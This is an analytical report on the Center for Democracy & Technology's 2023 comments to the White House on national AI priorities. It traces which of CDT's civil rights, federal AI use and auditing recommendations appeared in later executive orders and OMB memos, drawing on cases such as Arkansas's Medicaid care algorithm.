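# The Center for Democracy & Technology's 2023 Comments to the White House on National AI Priorities

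## The White House request and CDT's reply

On 7 July 2023 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit in Washington, sent the White House nine pages of advice on artificial intelligence. The Biden administration was planning a National AI Strategy and had invited public comment. CDT made four recommendations. The government should put civil rights first and address the harms automated systems already cause. It should hold its own use of AI to strict rules. It should coordinate AI policy better, perhaps through a new office close to the president. It should also help a field of independent AI auditors grow.

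Some of CDT's recommendations became federal policy, at least for a while. It is harder to tell whether CDT's letter contributed to that.

### What the White House asked

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the invitation. Congress created the office in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. It also produces strategies and plans, but it does not regulate companies.

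A request for information (RFI) is a nonbinding notice in which a US agency invites public comment, usually before it has proposed anything. Under the terms of OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), replying was voluntary, respondents bore their own costs, and no reply could turn into a contract. OSTP promised to consider every comment, but not to answer any. However, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that also replied, told commenters in its guide, CAIDP's *OSTP RFI*, that they were entitled to a "reasoned response". The law requires roughly that when an agency makes a binding rule and has to respond to significant comments, but OSTP was not making a rule.

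The White House announced the request on 23 May 2023 in *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the notice three days later, and commenters had until 5 p.m. on 7 July to respond. They could write up to ten pages, excluding a cover page and references. They could answer any of the questions but had to identify them by number.

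OSTP asked 29 questions. Eight were on rights, safety and national security, five on equity and civil rights, three on democracy and civic participation, seven on economic growth and jobs, and five on public services. The last invited any other comments. The subjects included the possible licensing of AI systems (question 3), AI's effect on the country's target for cutting greenhouse gases (question 8), and competition in the market for advanced AI (question 23). OSTP asked little about research and development because it had recently sought public comment on that. It also said it would draw on responses to five other requests for comment, so people who had answered those did not need to repeat themselves.

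The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the White House received 491 comments, including CDT's letter. Among the other commenters, IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, and Google wanted a national council on AI security and competitiveness. Both companies opposed a single AI "super regulator".

### Who CDT is and who pays for it

CDT was founded in 1994 and works on privacy, government surveillance, online speech, elections and, increasingly, AI. CDT's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists a staff of almost 50, led by its president, Alexandra Reeve Givens. In 2023 CDT opened an AI Governance Lab, which works directly with AI companies on good practice and gives technical help to other advocates and policymakers.

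According to the report, CDT's money comes from "foundations, companies, and individuals". The Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* page lists grants of $750,000 in 2023 and $1.2 million in 2025, both for general support, which CDT could spend as it saw fit. Packard also helped start the AI Governance Lab, with the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment. The MacArthur Foundation has made grants to CDT since at least 2007. CDT's revenue for 2024 was $11.3 million, according to ProPublica's *Center For Democracy And Technology* page, which draws on tax filings.

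In its July letter, CDT wanted federal vendors to face tougher conditions and did not want companies left to write the standards for auditing their own products. These positions do not seem to favor industry, even though CDT has corporate donors and advises the government on rules for companies.

### The documents CDT built on

CDT (2023) argued largely from commitments that the administration had already made. Three documents come up again and again.

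The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which OSTP published in October 2022, sets out five nonbinding principles for automated systems that affect people's rights. Systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. They should respect people's privacy and give them a say over their data. People should know when an automated system is in use and get an explanation of how it affected them. They should also be able, where appropriate, to opt out and reach a person instead.

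The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, and it divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out the context and what could go wrong), measure (test for those risks) and manage (act on the results).

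Executive Order 14091, which President Biden signed on 16 February 2023, is mostly about racial equity across the federal government. Biden also used it to tell agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system unjustifiably treats people worse on grounds such as race, sex or disability. Of the three documents, only this order was binding, and only on federal agencies. In much of its letter, CDT tries to turn principles the White House had already endorsed into duties that agencies would have to carry out.

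This was a sensible way to write to a friendly administration, because an official who agreed with the Blueprint already agreed with part of CDT's advice. But it also tied the advice to documents that a later president could rewrite or revoke.

### What the reply covers and what it leaves out

CDT followed OSTP's instructions and put question numbers under each of its four headings.

| CDT's recommendation | Questions cited | Main requests |
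|---|---|---|
| Center civil rights, democratic values and the public interest | 10, 12, 20 | Attention to present harms; a binding Blueprint; a voice for affected communities |
| Lead by example in the government's own AI | 24–28 | Firm guidance for agencies; bans on some uses; better public lists of AI uses; one broad definition of AI |
| Keep agencies active and coordinate them | 13, 19, 29 | More enforcement sector by sector; more staff and money; possibly an "AI policy czar", then a permanent office |
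| Build up independent auditing | 1–3, 11–13 | Open standard-setting; auditors with both independence and expertise |

CDT cited 15 of the 29 questions, including questions 12 and 13 twice each. It cited all five questions on public services and four of the five on civil rights, but only three of the eight on rights, safety and national security, two of the seven on the economy, and none of the three on democracy.

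CDT also did not fully answer some of the questions it cited. In question 2, OSTP asked how to apply the Blueprint and the Framework to specific kinds of AI, and gave large language models as its example, but CDT never mentions them. CDT mentions content-generating AI only briefly, in a footnote on what "AI" means, although it cited question 27, on generative AI in government, and question 13, which partly concerns the use of generative AI to make sexualized images of people without their consent. In question 24, OSTP asked how the government could best use AI to improve its services. CDT replied mainly that agencies should first ask whether AI belongs in a given service at all, which is a fair answer but probably not the one OSTP wanted.

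CDT did not answer the questions on national security and cybersecurity, climate, elections and AI-generated content, market competition, or job training and new kinds of work. It also skipped both questions that were chiefly about AI's benefits (9 and 17). The comments do mention national security, calling it and the fear of mass job losses "important" concerns that tend to draw attention away from present harms. They also say that good governance helps competition.

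Part of the explanation is in CDT's first footnote, which cites three earlier filings: one on worker surveillance from June 2023, one on AI accountability from the same month, and one from January 2022 on how biometric technologies affect disabled people. All three answered requests on OSTP's list of five, and OSTP had said it would consider responses to those requests, so CDT had little reason to repeat their contents.

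Earlier filings do not explain the gaps on elections, climate and competition, because CDT pointed to none on those topics. CDT also had room to say more, since its letter ran nine pages with footnotes and the ten-page limit did not count references. It was clearly interested in elections, as its annual report describes a whole program of work on them. CDT most likely chose to press a few connected points hard. That is a drawback in a letter about national strategy. Someone has to decide what happens when, for example, a security agency wants an AI system that a civil rights office would forbid, and CDT's letter gives the drafter of a strategy little help with that.

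### What became of the strategy

The White House seems never to have published the National AI Strategy. MeriTalk still described it as "upcoming" in July 2023. No published version has surfaced since, nor has any announcement that the White House had dropped it.

Executive Order 14110 probably took its place, though this is an inference from timing and scope that no official seems to have confirmed. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, less than four months after the comment period closed, and it addresses many of the same issues. The opening section of the order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists dangers including fraud, discrimination, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. In *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published a year later, the White House measured its progress on AI from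 the order.

Two other documents are easy to mistake for the missing strategy. The National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which OSTP released the same day it announced the request, guides federal research spending. In April 2025 the government asked the public how to rewrite that plan, according to NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was issued under a different president and drew on a different round of comments.

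The main dates are these:

- **23 May 2023:** OSTP announces its request for information.
- **7 July 2023:** The comment period closes, and CDT replies.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes it on his first day back in office.
- **6 February 2025:** OSTP publishes a request for comment on a new AI Action Plan.
- **23 July 2025:** The White House releases the plan.

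The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked Executive Order 14091 on the same day as Biden's AI order, removing one of CDT's three foundations. In its February notice, OSTP (2025) justified revoking the AI order by writing that it had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate".

The Action Plan is the closest thing the United States now has to the strategy that OSTP promised in 2023, though its priorities are very different. The House Science Committee (2026) lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Caitlin Andrews reported in *White House unveils AI Action Plan* that the White House also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Risk Management Framework. CDT's vice president of policy, Samir Jain, called the plan "unbalanced"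 but credited it for supporting open models, evaluations and security. The administration has continued to build on the plan. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* notes, among other steps, a December 2025 order that set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge.

### Adoption and influence

Executive Order 14110 came soon after CDT's letter and resembled it in places. That resemblance shows some *adoption*, meaning that a later policy matches what CDT asked for. Anyone can check this by comparing the two texts. Showing *influence*, meaning that CDT's comment helped to cause the match, would also require evidence that the policy would have come out differently if CDT had sent nothing.

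CDT's reply may not have changed federal policy. Some of what CDT wanted was already on the way. CDT itself noted that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells agencies how they may use and buy AI, was drafting guidance that Congress had ordered in a 2020 law. Other groups were also asking for the same things. On the day CDT replied, the Center for American Progress (2023), a Washington think tank, urged the White House to make the AI Bill of Rights binding law, and CAIDP called for its implementation.

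CDT had also made its case in other ways. Givens testified to Senate committees in March and June 2023, and on 13 June CDT, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and a coalition of 60 organizations wrote to the White House about civil rights in AI policy. Any influence CDT had on the White House may therefore not have come from the July comment.

In its annual report, CDT describes "important wins" in the executive order. One example is Biden's instruction to the Department of Education to develop guidance on AI, which CDT says it had urged. The July letter contains no such request, so if CDT influenced the instruction, it did so through other work. Annual reports are also meant to show supporters that their money did some good, which gives CDT a reason to emphasize its influence.

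An official document crediting the comment would show its influence. So would drafts from before and after 7 July that changed in the direction CDT wanted, emails or meeting notes in which officials discussed the comment, or an account from someone who worked on the order. Nobody appears to have published such evidence.

Without more direct evidence that CDT influenced a later policy, shared details can help a little. A general commitment to civil rights is no evidence, because dozens of groups wanted one and the administration had already made it. A match with one of CDT's more unusual, specific proposals would count for more. CDT wanted all the agencies' lists of AI uses in one standardized, machine-readable resource, and it suggested an AI office modeled on the Office of the National Cyber Director, which by law can have up to 75 staff. If a later policy had included a feature that specific,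 and no one else had asked for it, coincidence would be less likely.

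## Civil rights and present harms first

CDT wanted the White House to start with software that companies and governments were already using to make decisions about people. Much of the public discussion of AI in 2023 was instead about machines replacing workers or creating new threats to national security.

### CDT's argument

Automated systems already help decide who gets a home, a job, a loan, a place in school, medical care or public benefits, and where police focus. According to CDT, some of these systems deny people important opportunities, and marginalized groups suffer most.

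CDT also said that people who cannot find out how a system reached a decision will struggle to challenge it, even when civil rights or consumer protection law supports their case. Regulators have the same trouble when they investigate. CDT concluded that any national AI strategy had to address these harms directly, in both business and government.

CDT thought federal regulation had fallen behind the technology, but it objected to opacity because opacity kept people from using the laws they already had.

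CDT offered little evidence in this part of the letter, though. It cited the administration's publications and a magazine article, and it named no system that had wrongly denied anyone anything. A well-documented example from Arkansas was available, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) cited it later in comments to the Trump administration.

### The Arkansas care algorithm

Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes, pays for aides who help some disabled Arkansans with everyday tasks. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person received. In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set the hours instead. The Markup (2020) reported that the algorithm relied on a survey with questions such as whether a person needed help eating or using the bathroom.

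The new system cut care for nearly half the people in the program, according to Tech Policy Press. Seven recipients sued in January 2017. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, they alleged that their hours had fallen by 43% on average, and the state supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favor. In May 2018, county judge Wendell Griffen told the state to stop using the formula, which had set hours for about 8,000 people, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

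The case supports CDT's claim that automated systems already make serious decisions. It also shows why CDT extended its concerns to simple software, since the algorithm was a 16-page formula that many people would not call AI.

The evidence on opacity is more mixed. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* that the director of the responsible state division and his senior staff had testified that they did not understand the algorithm. Advocates learned only during the lawsuit that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, a mistake that The Markup says lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Nobody could have found that mistake by reading a letter about their own reduced hours, and winning an individual appeal would not have changed the algorithm for everyone else.

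The recipients still won in court, although opacity made their challenge slow and dependent on free lawyers. Griffen ruled for them because the state had not given adequate public notice before it began using the algorithm, an issue unrelated to discrimination. So the case is good evidence that opacity hides mistakes, but weaker evidence that it keeps people from using civil rights law.

Arkansas is the case that least fits CDT's picture of regulators who cannot see what is happening. The state says the federal Medicaid agency approved the program on the understanding that Arkansas would adopt an "objective tool". According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal official later ruled out a return to nurses' judgment, writing that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion." The federal government helped pay for the program and pushed the state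 toward automation, yet it does not seem to have caught the vendor's mistakes. That is arguably a better reason for a national strategy than the one CDT gave.

Better testing would not have resolved every case. Some people lost hours of care because of the vendor's mistakes, but others presumably lost them because the formula, working as designed, gave them fewer hours than a nurse had. Whether those people were wronged depends on whether the nurses had assigned the right number of hours, which is a question about care budgets as much as software.

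Arkansas was not alone, though evidence from one state cannot show how common such failures are. Brown, Richardson and colleagues (2020) examined a decade of lawsuits over benefits algorithms in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, a report for CDT. They concluded that these tools frequently cut or deny benefits, often unfairly. But lawsuits are a skewed sample, since people rarely sue over a system that works.

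### Do safeguards help innovation?

CDT also argued that safeguards promote innovation and competition, because a business or agency that uses an unfit or discriminatory system can end up in court or lose money. It addressed this argument to officials who worried about holding back American companies.

Arkansas spent 16 months defending its formula before Griffen stopped it, which shows that bad systems are expensive. But it does not show that a given safeguard costs less than the failures it prevents, and CDT gave no figures. A company could also reply that the threat of lawsuits already gives it enough reason to be careful. CDT's best answer is probably its point about opacity, since lawsuits discourage bad systems only if the people harmed can find out what happened.

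### Making the Blueprint binding

CDT wanted the administration to turn the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into "binding administration policy". A president can do this without Congress, through an executive order or OMB guidance. Agencies would then have to apply the Blueprint's five principles to their own systems, and could impose them on contractors and grantees. The policy would not apply to a landlord or bank that receives no federal money, and the next president could withdraw it.

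The demand came from *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights*, a coalition letter of 13 June that CDT had signed and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights published. The groups asked OMB to require the Blueprint's steps for every automated system that the government develops, uses, buys "or otherwise funds". The funding clause matters for a case like Arkansas because federal money helps pay for Medicaid. Under such a rule, the state would probably have had to test its algorithm, explain it to recipients and let them reach a person who could reconsider the result.

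On 3 August, less than four weeks after its reply to OSTP, CDT joined eight other groups in asking the administration for more. The administration had by then announced that it was preparing an executive order on AI, and the groups' letter, which the Center for American Progress (2023) sent to Biden and Vice President Harris, set out what the order should contain. The groups wanted agencies to submit plans within 90 days, carry them out in full within a year, and stop using any system that did not comply. They also opposed any exemption for law enforcement or national security, a subject CDT's July reply had not addressed. They now thought OMB guidance would not be enough without an executive order behind it.

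Exemptions mattered because they were a weakness of the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). In it, OSTP wrote that the principles might not suit some government missions, and that police might need to limit or withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. Yet mistakes by police are among the most serious present harms. In October 2023, sixteen members of Congress wrote to Biden about a Black woman who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her earlier that year because of a false facial recognition match (Office of Senator Markey, 2023). The members also wanted the executive order to include the Blueprint and apply it to the whole government "wherever possible".

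A document with so many exceptions is hard to make binding. Someone would have had to decide how much testing is enough and when police may withhold information, and CDT's July reply does not help answer either question. The August letter from the nine groups helps a little. It lists specific duties for the principle on discrimination, including representative data, independent impact assessments and tests for disparities before and after a system goes into use, but leaves the equivalent lists for the other four principles to be worked out later.

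### Objections from business and a think tank

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, favored voluntary measures in its response to the same OSTP request. When OSTP asked how to apply the Blueprint and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the Chamber wrote only about the Framework. It argued that flexible practices could stay ahead of rules that "may quickly become outdated". For higher-risk uses, it accepted that a developer might issue a certification explaining the standards it holds itself to. On discrimination, it recommended research funding, education, computing power, open source tools and access to government data, none of which would require anyone to fix a discriminatory system.

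The worry that rules will become outdated is reasonable for detailed technical requirements, but less so for a duty to tell people that software made a decision about them. The nine groups argued that the Blueprint's principles could adapt to new technology, and that following NIST's framework did not replace following them. Voluntary standards also work best where unhappy customers can leave, and a disabled person on Medicaid in Arkansas could not switch to a different algorithm.

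The Center for Data Innovation (2023), part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the Blueprint's privacy principle "overly stringent" because OSTP wanted organizations to collect data only for specific, narrow goals. The Center argued that startups often do not know at first which data will be valuable, and that developers could not have trained many of today's AI systems under strict limits. CDT did not address this objection in July, and in August it signed a letter asking for such limits on federal agencies and contractors. The objection is weaker there, since an agency that hands out benefits has less need than a startup to collect data in the hope of finding a use for it.

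The Center also thought governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology, much as they control nuclear weapons but not the study of nuclear physics. CDT could agree with most of that, since the present harms it lists come from applications of AI.

A harder objection for CDT comes from its example of Boston's school buses. The district had long set school start times by hand, and wealthier, whiter schools mostly got the later ones. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an algorithm that shared the desirable start times equally among the major racial groups. It also cut 50 of the district's 650 buses and $5 million from its budget. Parents protested, and the district dropped the plan.

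Rejecting an algorithm can therefore leave an unfair human decision in place. CDT's July reply does not address this problem because it considers the harms of automated systems without comparing them to the decisions people made before. Much of the Arkansas dispute was about that comparison, since the federal agency distrusted nurses' discretion and the plaintiffs wanted it back. However, the Center's own lesson from Boston was that algorithms gain legitimacy when officials involve the community throughout. This is close to CDT's request that the White House listen to the people AI affects.

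### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Someone who puts catastrophic risk first could accept everything CDT believed about the harm in Arkansas and still give it lower priority. A judge could stop the formula, and the state could restore people's hours, though it could not give back the months they had spent without help. Nobody could undo a pandemic that a terrorist started with help from an AI model. On this view, the government should use its limited expertise to prevent such a disaster first, even if the chance of one is small.

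The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) did not argue in 2023 that disasters of this kind were unlikely. It gave a fuller answer in March 2025, when it urged NIST to write standards for both current problems, such as discrimination, privacy harms and systems that do not work, and the risks of chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Doing both is sensible, but CDT did not suggest how an agency with ten people who can test AI models should decide what they work on.

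The disagreement is sharper over open models, which anyone can download. CDT opposed restricting them, saying the evidence did not justify it "at this time", but wanted the government to monitor their capabilities. A critic would answer that developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the evidence may arrive too late. CDT was judging the models of early 2025, and its position gets harder to defend as open models become more capable.

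### What Executive Order 14110 adopted

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave something to both sides. It mentioned the Blueprint by name only twice, first in a list of earlier steps that the administration would build on. The second mention was in an instruction to OMB to set required minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, drawing on the Blueprint and NIST's framework where appropriate. The order listed public consultation, checks on data quality, action against discrimination, notice, monitoring, and human review of harmful decisions. The list did not include the explanations or the chance to opt out that the Blueprint called for, though OMB could add to it.

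This was partial adoption of what CDT and its allies had asked for.

| Document | How the Blueprint would bind agencies | Deadlines | Police and national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 13 June | OMB guidance | None | Fairer use of police technology; exemptions not discussed |
| CDT, 7 July | "Guidance and other actions" | None | Exemptions not discussed |
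| Center for American Progress and eight other groups, 3 August | Executive order, with OMB guidance on the details | Plans in 90 days, full implementation in a year | No exemptions |
| White House, 30 October | OMB minimum practices drawn partly from the Blueprint | OMB guidance in 150 days | National security systems exempt; a report on AI in criminal justice within a year |

Biden's order also had a section on civil rights. It told the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, to publish a plan on the automated systems that states use to run its benefits programs. The plan was to promote notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers. These measures would have addressed much of what went wrong in Arkansas, but a federal plan does not by itself require a state to act. Other agencies were to write guidance on hiring by federal contractors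 and on software that screens tenants. Biden only "encouraged" independent regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to act. The order also created no right that a person could enforce against the government in court, so people like the Arkansas plaintiffs would still have needed another law to sue under.

Biden's executive order was stricter about the most powerful models. Companies had to tell the government about plans to train models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks, or that might evade human control. They also had to report how they protected those models from theft and what safety tests had found. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, these rules applied to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological data.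 The order's most direct demands on private companies therefore concerned future dangers, while its civil rights provisions were mostly instructions to agencies. CDT had not asked for the reporting rules in its July comments.

Nothing here shows that CDT's July reply influenced the order. CDT had presented the demand to make the Blueprint binding as a coalition's, and members of Congress were making the same demand. Even Biden's use of OMB guidance, which matches the June letter, is weak evidence of influence because Congress had already required OMB to write some guidance.

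Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden issued it, and its civil rights instructions lapsed. The Blueprint, by then a former administration's document, was again only a statement of principles.

### The same case to a different president

On 14 March 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) sent the new administration 15 pages of advice on its planned AI Action Plan. CDT relied on three documents from Trump's first term and did not mention the Blueprint or either of the Biden orders that Trump had revoked. In Executive Order 13859 (2019), Trump called for protecting civil liberties and privacy in the use of AI. In Executive Order 13960 (2020), he set out principles for federal agencies' own AI, including respect for civil rights. In memo M-21-06 (2020), OMB advised agencies to consider risks to civil rights when deciding how to regulate private companies' AI. CDT argued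 that both parties and much of industry had since accepted these ideas, and that NIST's framework closely matched them.

CDT had used the same method in 2023, when it argued from Biden's commitments, and it also kept much of the substance. It still wanted bias testing, public engagement, and notice and appeals for people affected by AI in high-risk settings. It added that prosecutors should tell defendants when AI had produced evidence or leads against them. On national security, it went further than in July 2023 and asked for an independent oversight body with access to classified information.

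CDT's reasons had changed more. In 2023 it had mentioned marginalized groups in its first paragraph. Now it presented bias largely as a failure of effectiveness, arguing that a biased police system could send investigators after the wrong suspect, wasting their time and perhaps depriving someone of their liberty. It also put more emphasis on public trust, which it thought people and businesses needed before they would adopt AI. With no binding Blueprint to ask for, CDT put more weight on NIST's voluntary standards, which moved it somewhat closer to the Chamber's 2023 position.

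CDT also criticized the administration, expressing "deep alarm" at reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, was using AI to help decide on layoffs and spending cuts without explaining how. It pointed out that this secrecy went against the transparency Trump had ordered in 2020.

The July 2025 Action Plan, which CDT called "unbalanced", included some of what CDT had asked for on open models and evaluations. But the White House also wanted to remove references to diversity from the NIST framework, which CDT had recommended to both administrations.

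## What counts as AI, and how the government may use it

Rules on federal AI protect people only from systems that an agency recognizes as AI. CDT therefore asked the government to adopt one definition, broad enough to cover every automated system that risks violating fundamental rights. It also wanted limits on when agencies could use these systems, and better public lists of them.

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, OMB published a draft of guidance that Congress had ordered in the AI in Government Act of 2020. The final memo, M-24-10, followed in March 2024. Russell Vought, OMB's director under Trump, replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), cites the same 2020 law as its reason. That law helps explain why agencies still had rules on AI after Trump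 revoked Biden's order.

### The case for one broad definition

CDT thought simple software could treat people as unfairly as complex software. It also pointed out that each law or executive order on AI has its own definition of the term, and agencies' duties depend on which definition applies. An agency with several definitions to choose from may report a system under one and overlook it under another.

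CDT's example was NASA. *NASA's Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2023), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found that NASA had one definition of AI in its ethics framework, another in its plan for responsible AI and a third on an internal website. Only one definition mentioned robots, for example, which could affect whether staff counted software that automates repetitive office tasks as AI. Staff told the auditors that they reported AI according to their own understanding of the term.

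The number of AI uses NASA reported rose from 18 in 2024 to 425 in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A NASA spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, said the agency's actual use had not changed much. Reporting requirements had changed, and NASA now included research and development projects that it had previously left out.

In a similar earlier case, NASA spent two years compiling its first inventory, then cut the number of entries by 84% between March and October 2022. Officials told NASA's Office of Inspector General that they had removed planned and proposed projects. The Hill reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted both planned and actual uses and found 390 at NASA, the most of any agency.

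So NASA is a weaker example for CDT than it first appears. Having three definitions probably confused people, but the largest swings seem to have come from disagreement over what counts as a *use*. Even a perfect definition of AI would not settle whether to list research projects and plans.

A broad definition also has drawbacks. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that some agencies had listed R and Stata, ordinary statistical programming languages, as uses of AI, occasionally several times. Such entries take up staff time and make the worrying ones harder to find. NASA's 425 entries include only one that the agency considers high-impact.

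CDT's wording would have excluded some of this clutter, because CDT wanted to cover only systems that put rights at risk. But someone would then have to judge a system's risk to know whether the definition covers it. CDT later acknowledged that this is hard, citing a study in which graduate-level computer scientists misjudged whom an AI system might harm and how.

### Where OMB drew the line

OMB handled the two questions separately, defining AI broadly and reserving its strictest safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, told agencies in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) that no system was too simple to qualify as AI. This was close to what CDT wanted and avoided the circularity in CDT's wording.

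However, Young excluded systems that follow only rules written by people. Arkansas's 16-page formula for home care would therefore probably have fallen outside the definition, even if a federal agency had run it. Losing care hours does a person the same harm whether a human or a machine learning program chose the cutoff.

OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) replied to the 208 comments OMB received on its draft guidance. Some commenters had asked OMB to add automated decision systems to the definition of AI. OMB declined because these systems do not always use AI, and because it wanted to keep the definition used in the law that had ordered the guidance. That is a reasonable legal argument, but it means CDT's broadest request may have required an act of Congress.

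CDT also objected to the exemption for AI inside common commercial products in Trump's 2020 order on federal AI. CDT thought agencies could use it to exclude a great deal. Young's definition of AI had no such exemption, but OMB brought it back in two April 2025 memos, one on using AI and one on buying it. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a summary of the memos, their definition of an "AI system" excludes common products with AI embedded in them, "such as a word processor or map navigation system."

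The exemption makes sense for a spelling checker, but less sense for a word processor that can summarize someone's application for benefits. Exempting a product by type ignores how it is used, though OMB itself had pointed out in 2024 that a tool for summarizing text needs different testing depending on whether employees use it on news articles or on veterans' applications.

Agencies do disclose some of this software. FedScoop reported that in 2025 some agencies published separate lists of commercial AI products for the first time. The lists included chatbots and features built into Adobe programs and iPhones. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the large agencies covered by a federal financial management law had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot.

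### Deciding whether to use AI at all

The table compares CDT's main requests on federal AI with the two memos on its use.

| CDT's request | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first whether AI is appropriate | Benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks | Safeguards in proportion to risk, with a push for faster adoption |
| Ban some uses | No bans on types of use; stop risky uses that lack the required safeguards | Stop high-impact uses if agencies cannot properly reduce the risks |
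| Cover AI that agencies fund | Safeguards encouraged for grants, not required | Applies to AI developed, used or acquired by agencies or on their behalf |
| Merge the inventories into one file | Yearly lists from each agency | Yearly lists continue |

CDT wanted agencies to ask whether a service should use AI before asking how to make it safe. The draft of M-24-10 already required agencies to document the benefits they expected. In comments to OMB on 5 December 2023, CDT (2023) asked that agencies also be required to compare those benefits with those of non-AI options.

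The final memo explicitly required agencies to show that AI suited a task better than the alternatives only when they could not measure its benefits in numbers. This is a strange gap, because an AI system can save money and still do worse than hiring more caseworkers.

An agency that went ahead with AI that affected people's rights had until 1 December 2024 to put the minimum safeguards in place or stop using the system. The safeguards included everything listed in Biden's order, such as public consultation and human review. Young added tests in realistic conditions and, where practicable, a chance to opt out of the AI and deal with a person instead, with exceptions for fraud and criminal investigations. Agencies had to explain individual decisions only where another rule already required it.

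CDT welcomed these safeguards but worried about waivers. Under the draft, an agency's own chief AI officer could waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or get in the way of critical operations. CDT wanted a strong presumption against waivers, and wanted agencies to publish their reasons for any they granted. OMB kept the power to waive but added a requirement that agencies review their waivers every year and publish a summary of each with its justification.

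The tone changed with the administration. The White House (2025) quoted the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blaming slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." Vought told agencies to be "forward-leaning" and to remove requirements that held back innovation. But Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* described the new guidance on using AI as similar to the old. Agencies must still manage the risks of high-impact AI and stop using it when they cannot. Even so, an official under orders to speed up adoption is less likely to decide that a service should do without AI.

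### Face recognition and outright bans

CDT wanted separate policies on the riskiest uses of AI, including "bright line bans when appropriate." Its example was face recognition, which some agencies use to check the identity of people applying for services. CDT noted that these systems had historically been less accurate for people with darker skin, and that even an accurate system would raise problems of fairness, privacy and security.

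The second point is the better argument for a ban. If testing reveals that a system makes too many mistakes, a developer may be able to fix them, but testing can't settle whether people should have to hand over a scan of their face to get benefits.

Other commenters gave OMB a longer list of uses to prohibit, including predictive policing and software that claims to recognize emotions. OMB refused to ban any of them, arguing that its safeguards already dealt with the concerns while leaving room for beneficial uses. But it added advice on buying face recognition and other biometric systems, and it expanded the list of biometric uses that agencies had to presume affected people's rights.

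OMB's approach suits a technology like face recognition, which can also help identify a missing child. The weakness of this approach is that the agency that wants a system usually decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A ban takes that decision away from the agency. But CDT never said which uses it would ban, so its July letter gave OMB no specific ban to consider.

Agency-specific guidance has continued under Trump. According to MeriTalk, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has advised agencies to use more AI in recruitment but to apply the rules on high-impact AI when AI affects who gets a job. This partly matches CDT's request for policies on particular high-risk uses, though OPM aims to expand that use.

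### AI that the government pays for

Federal money also pays for AI that federal agencies don't run. In its December comments, CDT described public housing authorities that used Department of Housing and Urban Development grants to buy surveillance cameras, many of them with face recognition. The grants were for safety, but some authorities used the cameras to catch tenants breaking the terms of their leases and evicted them. The department later advised that the grants did not cover such uses.

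The draft memo did not apply to grants, and CDT proposed that chief AI officers oversee them. OMB replied that federal financial assistance was outside the memo's scope. In a footnote to the final version, Young encouraged agencies to consider the safeguards when setting conditions for grants, but did not require them to. Vought's memo does not seem to cover a state or housing authority that spends federal money on its own system either.

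CDT asked OMB to add the surveillance of public housing tenants to the list of uses that agencies must presume affect people's rights, and the final list includes it. Another of CDT's proposed additions, AI that targets union organizing, does not appear by name. The housing change could be evidence of CDT's influence, since OMB altered its draft as CDT had asked. But CDT made that request in its December comments rather than its July letter, and OMB did not name the commenters who had persuaded it.

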